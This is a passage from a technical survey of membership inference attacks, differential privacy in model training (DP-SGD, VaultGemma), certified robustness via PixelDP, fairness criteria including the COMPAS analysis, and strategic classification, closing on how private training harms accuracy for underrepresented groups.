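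### The likelihood-ratio attack

Models usually have a lower loss on records they saw in training, so the simplest attack calls a record a member if its loss is below a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on a network they had trained on half of CIFAR-10. The attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members, because a low loss often just means that an image is easy to classify.

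Their own attack, LiRA, allows for this by asking what loss to expect on each particular record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. For each one, the attacker takes the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct label and computes $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which roughly follows a bell curve. Fitting one curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that didn't gives the ratio

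$$\Lambda = \frac{\text{density of } \phi \text{ among models trained with the record}}{\text{density of } \phi \text{ among models trained without it}}.$$

The attacker calls the record a member if $\Lambda$ is large. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also underlies randomised smoothing, no other test based on $\phi$ has a higher true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate, provided the curves are accurate.

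Suppose the target model is 99.3% confident about a photo, so that $\phi = 5$. For an unusual photo, $\phi$ might average 6 with the photo in training and 2 without, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The ratio is then about 55, so the photo is very probably a member. For an easy photo, the averages might be 6.2 and 6. The ratio is then 0.8, so the attacker learns almost nothing, although the model's confidence is the same.

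With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, while the simple loss attack identified none on either. Their average accuracies on CIFAR-10 were much closer, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the loss attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that averages are the wrong measure of privacy. An attack that exposes 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses on the rest has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but only the first is dangerous. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

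According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), LiRA is still widely regarded as the best black-box attack at extremely low false-positive rates. The paper also found that the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss is closely related to LiRA's success, so developers can use this ratio to monitor the risk without running the attack.

### Strong attacks on language models

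Training hundreds of shadow models is practical for models trained on small photographs but not for large language models, so most researchers attacked language models with methods that need less computation. These methods often did no better than guessing. Some apparent successes came from a flawed test. Its non-members were texts written after the model was trained, so an attacker could recognise them by their content without consulting the model.

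In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 of them in each LiRA attack. They mainly measured AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. For models trained on each text once, with 20 tokens per parameter, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not steadily rise or fall with model size.

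Repeating the training data made the attack more effective. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Against a larger model trained for ten passes through the data, the AUC was 0.797.

AUC is the kind of average that Carlini and colleagues distrust, but the most confident guesses were also weak. For one model, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were members. Since half of the candidate texts were members, the true-positive rate was only about 2.5 times the false-positive rate, compared with 84 times for the CIFAR-10 result. Guesses about many individual texts could also flip when the order of the training data changed.

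Recognising a text didn't make it easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 members and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the easiest text, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it.

These results are reassuring for models trained with a single pass over a huge dataset, but less so for fine-tuning, where developers often make several passes over a small, sensitive one.

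### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy replaces the search for attacks with a condition on the training procedure. Let $M$ be a procedure that involves randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two training sets that differ by the addition or removal of one record. Cresswell gives the standard definition, in which $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

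$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the output probabilities, and $\delta$ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record in full with probability $\delta$ would still meet the definition, so $\delta$ has to be tiny.

The limit on attackers follows in one step. Any attacker, however clever, calls some models "trained with $z$" and the others "trained without $z$". Let $S$ be the set of models that get the answer "with". If $D$ contains $z$ and $D'$ doesn't, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

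$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

Applying the definition to the "without" answers, with the two training sets swapped, gives $1-\text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR}) + \delta$. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives the limit on the advantage that Salem and colleagues quote:

$$\text{Adv} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

With $\delta$ close to zero, the limits are:

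| Privacy parameter | Most members caught at 0.1% false positives | Most members caught at 0.001% false positives | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.0016% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0027% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.0074% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.055% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.0% | 0.9993 |

With a privacy parameter of 1, an attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives can identify at most 0.27% of members. With a parameter of 8, the limit is almost useless unless the attacker accepts hardly any false positives. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a certain patient's file was in the training data. Seeing the model can raise this to at most 0.27% with a parameter of 1, but to about 75% with a parameter of 8.

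The limit holds for an attacker with unlimited computing power who has the model's weights and knows every other training record. It also covers anything someone later computes from the model. But it applies to each record rather than each person, so if one person contributed $k$ records, the standard rule multiplies the privacy parameter by $k$.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each update has four steps:

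1. Draw a random batch $B$ of training records.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ for each record separately. If its length exceeds a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
3. Add up the shortened gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry, and divide by the batch size.
4. Move the weights $\theta$ a small step $\lambda$ against the result.

In symbols,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\lambda}{|B|}\Big[\sum_{i \in B} g_i \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\Big) + \sigma C\,\xi\Big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

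With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.3 stays the same. Each record can therefore change the sum by at most 1, and the noise hides a change of that size.

Each update still reveals a little, so the developer has to account for the total. A program called a privacy accountant computes $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from the noise level, the number of updates and the chance that a record appears in any one batch. A small chance strengthens the privacy guarantee because most updates then don't involve the record.

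This calculation often assumes a different sampling method from the one the code uses. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) points out that privacy accounting usually assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record has an independent chance of joining each batch. Most software instead shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches because that is faster. Developers still report the privacy parameter for Poisson sampling, even though the provable guarantee for shuffling is weaker.

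### What private training costs

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, entirely with DP-SGD. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open-weight model trained from the start with a differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee has $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Google used a version of Poisson sampling that keeps batches the same size, and adjusted the privacy accounting for it.

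Each batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the noise level $\sigma$ was 0.614. After division by the batch size, the noise vector across a billion weights has a length of about $0.04C$, while the averaged gradient can be up to $C$ long. With a batch of 500, the noise would be about 39 times as long as the largest possible averaged gradient. Google made 100,000 such updates on 2,048 chips, processing about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data.

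The resulting model was roughly as good as a non-private one from five years earlier. These are its scores, in per cent, on school science questions (ARC-E), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and trivia (TriviaQA):

| Model | Private | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 51.78 | 39.09 | 11.24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | No | 71.34 | 61.04 | 39.75 |
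| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | No | 51.10 | 47.91 | 6.00 |

The largest loss is in trivia, as expected, because the method limits what a model can learn from any single text. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had the models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it dates from 2019 and the Wikipedia articles from after 2020. VaultGemma made up facts in place of those it had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise, which spreads the model's probability over more possible next words.

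They also trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts. Without noise, a pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass over 15 passes. With a privacy parameter of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. These thresholds can't apply to large-scale training, since VaultGemma answers some trivia questions with a privacy parameter of 2. But the results suggest that private fine-tuning on a small collection may teach a model very little. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on recent articles about AI. Without privacy, its accuracy on those topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With a privacy parameter of 8, it was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning.

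How much performance a model loses to private training depends on what it is compared with. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), private fine-tuning on medical text lowered two models' scores on medical questions. For one of them, most of the drop came from the fine-tuning itself, since the original model beat both the private and non-private versions on every test. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning made a model memorise its training data almost completely, and the private versions did better on general text.

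Some noise is unavoidable. For one pass through shuffled data in $M$ updates, Ertan and van Dijk proved that either $\sigma$ is at least $1/\sqrt{2\ln M}$ or some attacker has an advantage of at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi \ln M}}\right).$$

With 100,000 updates, a noise level below 0.21 therefore allows an attacker's advantage of 0.46, the most that a privacy parameter of 1 permits. Longer training lowers this threshold only slightly, from 0.27 at a thousand updates to 0.19 at a million. In the paper's experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy substantially. VaultGemma's noise level is about three times the threshold for its number of updates, so very large batches can make such noise tolerable, though they require a lot of computation.

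Ertan and van Dijk put more blame on the assumed attacker, who sees every noisy update, than on the algorithm. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) objects similarly that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, while a deployed language model usually exposes only its outputs. That objection is fair for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, but not for VaultGemma, whose weights anyone can download.

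VaultGemma's guarantee is also limited to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. By the standard rule, the privacy parameter for seven copies of a sequence is 14, which provides practically no guarantee.

### Comparing measured leakage with the proved limit

An auditor can turn the limit around. If an attack achieves certain rates, the true privacy parameter must satisfy

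$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which gives $\ln 84 \approx 4.4$, so claiming a parameter of 1 for the network it attacked would be false. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, it identified 2.2% of members, which gives 7.7, though this estimate depends on only two or three false positives among 250,000 tests.

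Auditors use the same calculation to look for mistakes in the code or privacy accounting of privately trained models. They typically plant a canary, an unusual record that the model can learn only by memorising it, and train the model many times with and without it. If the measured lower bound exceeds the claimed parameter, the claim is false. Otherwise, the claim may be true, or the attack may be too weak to disprove it.

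The number of trained models also limits what an audit can show, much as the number of random samples limits a certified radius. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and the attack never makes a mistake. At 95% confidence, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the audit can't show that the privacy parameter is above about 5.8. Showing that it is at least 8 would take about 9,000 models of each kind.

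Measured leakage is often far below the proved limit. In *LLM-CEG*, private fine-tuning reduced the attacker's advantage from 0.358 to 0.10 or less, and a privacy parameter of 8 protected the data as well as a parameter of 0.5 did. The proved limits on the advantage are 0.9993 for a parameter of 8 and 0.24 for 0.5. However, the attack may have been stronger than the 0.358 suggests, because its AUC against the unprotected model was 0.876, which is possible only if some threshold gives an advantage of at least 0.50. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* reports a similar effect for GPT-2 and clinical notes. With privacy parameters from 0.22 to 6.37, the model predicted notes almost equally well whether or not they were in its training data.

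Google, too, tested VaultGemma by attacking it. Its researchers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the original text. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text.

The gap between measurement and proof arises because the proof covers the most exposed record and an attacker who knows all the others, while these tests used ordinary records and weaker attackers. Still, a developer who chooses a parameter of 8 because attacks fail there is relying on an empirical defence, since the proof at that level rules out very little. Lowering the parameter to 1 gives a real guarantee but a less capable model.

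### From private records to robust images

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, applied the definition to a single image. Their defence, PixelDP, treats the pixels as the records. Two images $x$ and $x'$ are neighbours if they differ by a perturbation of length at most $r$, and the random procedure is a classifier with noise added inside it.

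Let $E_k(x)$ be the average score, between 0 and 1, that the noisy classifier gives to class $k$. If the classifier is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private for such neighbours, then

$$E_k(x) \le e^{\varepsilon} E_k(x') + \delta.$$

This follows because an average score is the integral of $\Pr[\text{score} > t]$ over $t$ from 0 to 1, and the definition applies at every $t$. After an attack, the winning class $k$ therefore keeps a score of at least $(E_k(x) - \delta)/e^{\varepsilon}$, and a rival $i$ gets at most $e^{\varepsilon}E_i(x) + \delta$. The label can't change if the winner's minimum exceeds every rival's maximum, which means that

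$$E_k(x) > e^{2\varepsilon} \max_{i \ne k} E_i(x) + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, the top score must be at least 2.72 times the runner-up's for the prediction to be certified. Scores of 0.7 and 0.2 meet this condition, but 0.6 and 0.3 don't.

The noise can go into the image or into an early layer of the network, as long as the developer limits how much the preceding layers can magnify a change. The guarantee then holds for everything computed after the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy network in front of Inception, a large image classifier that Google had already trained. This produced the first certificates for a network of that size on ImageNet. They estimated the average scores from repeated runs, which adds a small chance of error.

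PixelDP certified about 60% of images in both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.1, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 9 points. On photographs of house numbers, it was 55% accurate under attacks of length 0.5, compared with 17% for an earlier certified defence that worked only with smaller networks.

The certificates are smaller than they need to be because the definition of differential privacy doesn't use the exact shape of the noise. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ added to the image and average scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ certifies a radius of about 0.2. The later formula for randomised smoothing gives 0.64 when the classifier's votes split in the same proportions.

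PixelDP does not protect the privacy of the training data. Its guarantee covers changes to the image being classified but does not limit how much a training record can influence the network.

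## Fairness, and people who adapt to a classifier

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) adapted differential privacy to decisions about people, years before PixelDP applied it to images. The paper proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, which researchers now call individual fairness.

### Treating similar people similarly

Suppose a bank is deciding on loans. Let $d(x,x')$ measure how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the loan, and let $M(x)$ be the probabilities of the possible decisions for applicant $x$. Individual fairness requires

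$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le d(x,x') \quad \text{for all applicants } x, x',$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This is a Lipschitz condition, like the one behind some certified networks. If $D$ is the difference in the chance of approval, two applicants at a distance of 0.05 must have chances within 5 percentage points of each other. A bank that approves everyone above a fixed score breaks this rule, because applicants just above and just below the threshold get opposite decisions. It would need a lottery for borderline cases. If $D$ compares the ratio of the probabilities instead, the condition becomes the inequality of differential privacy, with applicants in place of training sets.

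Once $d$ is fixed, a linear program finds the most useful classifier that satisfies the condition. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose $d$ or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public. They admit that justifying the choice of $d$ is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. If $d$ counts a poor postcode as a relevant difference, the bank can treat the people who live there worse and still satisfy the definition.

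### Comparing groups

Group criteria need no measure of similarity. Let $A$ be an applicant's group, let $Y=1$ mean that the applicant would repay, and let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the bank approves the loan.

| Criterion | What must be equal in every group | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid A]$ | The share of applicants approved |
| Equalised odds | $\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A]$ and $\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A]$ | The share approved among those who would repay, and among those who wouldn't |
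| Predictive parity | $\Pr[Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A]$ | The share of approved applicants who repay |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds and a weaker version, equal opportunity, that covers only people who would repay. The paper raised two objections to demographic parity. First, a bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and approving the same share of the other at random. Second, if repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which equalised odds always allows.

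Hiding each applicant's group from the classifier doesn't guarantee any of these, since other features can reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro instead adjust a finished classifier, using different thresholds for different groups and sometimes choosing randomly between two thresholds. Their method requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision.

All three criteria use only the statistics of groups, outcomes and decisions, so they don't show why a gap exists. Biased data could cause it, and so could private or adversarial training, as Cresswell describes.

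### Why the group criteria conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examines a dispute about COMPAS, a program that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not reoffended, the program had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied, also correctly, that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants with a high-risk rating were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

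Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the precision, the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and let FNR be the miss rate, the share of reoffenders rated low risk. In a group of $n$ people, the program correctly flags $np(1-\text{FNR})$ reoffenders. For each correct flag, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $n(1-p)$ people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

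$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups, the numbers per 1,000 people are:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
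| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Others in total | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The program also violates demographic parity, because it flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. If a high-risk rating adds six months to a sentence, people in the first group who wouldn't have reoffended serve 0.9 months longer on average than their counterparts in the second.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the program had equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups, its false positive rate would be 1.63 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because the program also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders.

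When base rates differ between groups, the identity implies that a program can't have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal miss rates across all of them. The one useful exception is a program that never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero in every group.

Any two of the three can still be equal across the groups, though sometimes only if the program makes many errors. To have a precision of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, the program would have to miss 80% of the reoffenders in the first group. With a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20% in both, its precision would be 89% in the first group and 67% in the second. The theorem concerns exact equality, and the conflict is small when base rates are close.

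None of this shows which criterion matters most or that COMPAS is unbiased. The base rates measure recorded reoffending, which biased policing could distort. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

### When applicants see the rule first

These criteria treat people's features as fixed, but people who know how a classifier works may change their features. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that the number of books in a child's home predicts success. If the school uses this for admissions, parents can buy many books and leave them unread.

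They model this as a Stackelberg game led by the classifier's owner. The owner publishes a classifier $f$, and an applicant with features $x$ may then change them to $x'$ at a cost of $c(x,x')$. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, the applicant chooses

$$x' \in \arg\max_{z}\,\big[f(z) - c(x,z)\big].$$

The owner wants the decision to be right for the original $x$. Both players can do well, unlike a spammer and a spam filter. For example, a good school can admit a good student.

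The difficulty of the owner's problem depends on the costs. If they have the form $\max(0, c_2(x') - c_1(x))$, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues can efficiently find a classifier whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to the best possible. With arbitrary costs, even approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a locally optimal classifier is hard too.

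The game is easy to solve when students are judged on a single score. Suppose a college wants to admit students whose original scores are at least 1.0. Admission is worth 1 unit of effort to a student, and raising a score by one point takes 2 units. Students will raise their scores by at most 0.5, assuming those who would just break even make the effort. With a threshold of 1.0, everyone with an original score of 0.5 or more gets in. The college therefore moves its threshold to 1.5, which students can reach only if they started at 1.0 or above. It now makes no mistakes, but a student who started at exactly 1.0 has to put in effort equal to the full value of admission.

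### Who pays for the higher threshold

Suppose a second group, B, has a cost of 4 per unit of score increase, compared with 2 for group A, perhaps because its members have less access to test preparation. They can raise their scores by only 0.25, so the threshold of 1.5 rejects qualified members with original scores from 1.0 up to 1.25. The table assumes that original scores in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so half of each group is qualified.

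| Threshold | Unqualified accepted, A | Unqualified accepted, B | Qualified rejected, B | Average cost for the qualified, A | Average cost for the qualified, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 1.375 | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan proved in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) that this pattern is general. If the college must use one threshold for everyone, its sensible choices here run from 1.25 to 1.5. Within that range, all the students it wrongly accepts are from the group with lower costs, and all those it wrongly rejects are from the group with higher costs. Equalised odds fails at every threshold in the table even though the two groups have identical scores and base rates, so Chouldechova's identity isn't the only source of conflict.

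In this example, the total number of errors is the same throughout the range, assuming evenly spread scores, equally large groups, equal penalties for both kinds of error, and costs proportional to the points gained. If each further point instead costs more than the last, the most accurate threshold is the highest one, which puts all the errors on group B. Separate thresholds of 1.5 for group A and 1.25 for group B would remove the errors, but the law rarely lets an institution set different rules for protected groups.

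The last two columns measure what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call social burden:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1} c(x,x') \;\Big|\; y=1\Big].$$

This is the average cost that qualified people would have to incur to get in, whether or not they choose to. For a broad class of costs, Milli and colleagues proved that an institution can't improve on the naive threshold's accuracy without increasing this burden. The Stackelberg threshold is the most accurate and the most burdensome of those worth considering. In the table, raising the threshold from 1.25 to 1.5 increases the difference in burden between the groups from 0.06 to 0.25.

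Even when both groups face equal costs, the burden is unequal if qualified members of one group start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Raising the lending threshold therefore widened the gap in burden. They used real scores but assumed a constant cost of raising them, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

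Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan found cases in which a subsidy meant to help group B leaves both groups worse off. Suppose the college uses a threshold of 1.25 because it would rather accept a weak student than reject a good one, and then starts to pay half of group B's costs. Everyone now pays 2 per unit, so the college raises its threshold to 1.5 and stops making mistakes. Nobody in either group gains from the change. For example, a student in group B with a score of 1.1 used to spend 0.60 to get in and now spends 0.80, and one with a score of 1.3 used to spend nothing and now spends 0.40.

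### Gaming and real improvement

Buying unread books can game a classifier without making a child a better student, while taking a course might lead to real improvement. According to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), most early work considered only gaming, while Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) studied people who can improve.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) compares the classifier's decision with the outcome after the applicant has changed. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that someone with features $x$ succeeds. In the standard game, an applicant who moves from $x$ to $x'$ still succeeds with probability $\eta(x)$, whereas in this paper's game the probability becomes $\eta(x')$.

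Suppose the chance of success at the college follows an S-shaped logistic curve, with 12% at a score of 0.5, 50% at 1.0 and 88% at 1.5. If starting scores are evenly spread and raising a score takes 2 units of effort per unit of score, the most accurate threshold is about 1.42. A student who starts at 0.92 has a 42% chance of success, but working to reach the threshold raises that chance to 84%. A threshold of 1.5 would discourage this student from trying.

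Shrivastava and colleagues state that with one feature, the best threshold always lies between the naive one and the anti-gaming one, which are 1.0 and 1.5 here. This is true only under a further condition on $\eta$. For example, if the chance of success stayed near 50% up to 1.5 and then jumped to nearly 100% at 1.6, a threshold of 1.6 would be more accurate than either.

The model also assumes that people who raise their score to a given level are as likely to succeed as those who started there. That is plausible for coursework but false for the attic full of books. Other methods require the designer to specify which features cause success, which the designer may not know. Whether test preparation counts as gaming is also disputable. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan treat it as giving no real benefit, although they note that it teaches some content.

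### Applicants who misjudge

The threshold of 1.5 works only if qualified students raise their scores as the theory predicts. If nobody did, it would reject half of the qualified students in both groups.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a user study in which participants tended to underestimate the weight of the most important feature and overestimate that of the least important one. The bias was larger when there were more features or the weights were more unequal. A standard formula for this bias can turn true weights of 0.7 and 0.3 into perceived weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the first feature takes 40% more effort to improve, working on it still raises the score more for the same effort, but a biased applicant would choose the second.

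Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an institution can lose as well as benefit when people are bad at gaming its classifier. Qualified people may give up or fall short, while unqualified people may try harder than they need to and get in.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds such mistakes into the game using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. Its applicants give losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, judge their prospects against a rough personal reference point, and misjudge probabilities. With the default settings, a 5% chance feels like 11% and an 80% chance like 68%. In the college example, loss aversion alone would make a cost of 2 per unit feel like 4.5, so students would raise their scores by at most 0.22. The threshold of 1.5 would then reject qualified students with scores up to 1.28. The paper calls this over-defence.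 Under-defence is the opposite error, in which applicants change more than the classifier allows for.

They trained simple classifiers on six datasets, including credit, income and spam data, and simulated the applicants' responses. In the mixed population, 20% of applicants were rational. The average accuracies over the six datasets, in per cent, were:

| Applicants | Classifier that expects rational applicants | Classifier based on prospect theory |
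|---|---|---|
| Rational | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Non-rational | 71.1 | 82.1 |
| Mixed | 72.8 | 79.2 |

In a separate test, removing any one of the three biases from the model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points. These experiments show that a wrong model of applicants can make a classifier less accurate. They are weak evidence that prospect theory is the right model, because they involved no real applicants and the simulated non-rational applicants followed the same kind of theory that the best-performing classifier assumed.

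### What a fairness certificate proves

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, certify a model's average loss in populations that differ from the training data. Let $P$ be the training distribution. The certificate is an upper bound on

$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(P,Q) \le \rho,$$

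where $Q$ must have the same base rate in every group. $H$ is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose the two groups in the reoffending example, with base rates of 50% and 20%, are equally large. The program's overall error rate is then 14%. If only the group sizes and base rates change, the certificate for $\rho = 0.2$ guarantees an error rate of at most about 18%. There is no certificate for $\rho$ below 0.11, because no population with equal base rates is that close to the data.

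Requiring equal base rates avoids the conflict in Chouldechova's identity. If the error rate for every combination of group and true label is at most $\epsilon$ in such a population, the gaps in demographic parity and equalised odds are also at most $\epsilon$. But the guarantee covers only these hypothetical populations, so a certified model may still treat groups unequally in the real one, and it does not cover the treatment of any individual. Kang and colleagues tested small networks on six datasets against 30,000 generated distributions. The bounds were close to the worst losses found when only the subgroup proportions changed, and looser when the people within each subgroup also changed.

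*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) directly certifies a bound on the gap between groups that holds for all populations within a given Wasserstein distance of the observed data. In its simplest form, this distance is the average amount by which people's features would have to change to turn one population into the other. The paper also accounts for the finite sample size, because measured gaps can vary sharply from one sample to the next.

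The choice of distance matters if the certificate is meant to cover people who adapt. When the college sets its threshold at 1.5, about 19% of students across the two groups move to exactly that score. The Hellinger distance between the old and new populations is 0.43, far above a budget of 0.2, because Hellinger distance doesn't depend on how far students move. Wasserstein distance does, and the average student's score rises by only 0.04, so even a small Wasserstein budget would cover the change.

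## What happens when defences are combined

A bank may want a loan classifier that is robust, private and fair, but a method that improves one of these properties often damages another. Cresswell found published conflicts in both directions for each of the ten pairs of his five properties. He deliberately left out cases in which one property helps another, so his catalogue is more useful for identifying possible conflicts than for estimating how common they are.

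### Privacy and fairness

DP-SGD shortens long gradients and adds noise. The model is often wrong about records from small or difficult groups, so these records tend to have the longest gradients and lose the most influence.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit. Compared with ordinary training, differentially private training with a privacy parameter of 6.23 lowered the network's accuracy from 97% to 77% on the 8s and from 99% to 98% on the 2s.

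Shortening the gradients without adding noise left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, as did adding noise without shortening them. Doing both caused the large loss. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. During private training, their average gradient reached a length of 170, but DP-SGD cut each gradient to a length of 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to every one of 431,000 weights. The network made large errors on the 8s, and the shortened, noisy gradients could hardly correct them. Cresswell, citing later work, calls the shortening the main cause of unequal accuracy, but in this experiment shortening alone lowered accuracy by only four points.

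Longer training didn't close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised the privacy parameter. When there were only 50 examples of the digit 8, the network couldn't learn the class at all with a privacy parameter below 10.

Private training also hurt performance more on darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rare groups of species, all of which were scarce in the training data. Scarcity wasn't the whole explanation, since the private model recognised reptiles well although they were fairly rare. However, a private language model trained on Reddit posts did much better than the ordinary one for users with tiny vocabularies. These users wrote mostly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single token, and the private model tended to predict whatever was most common.

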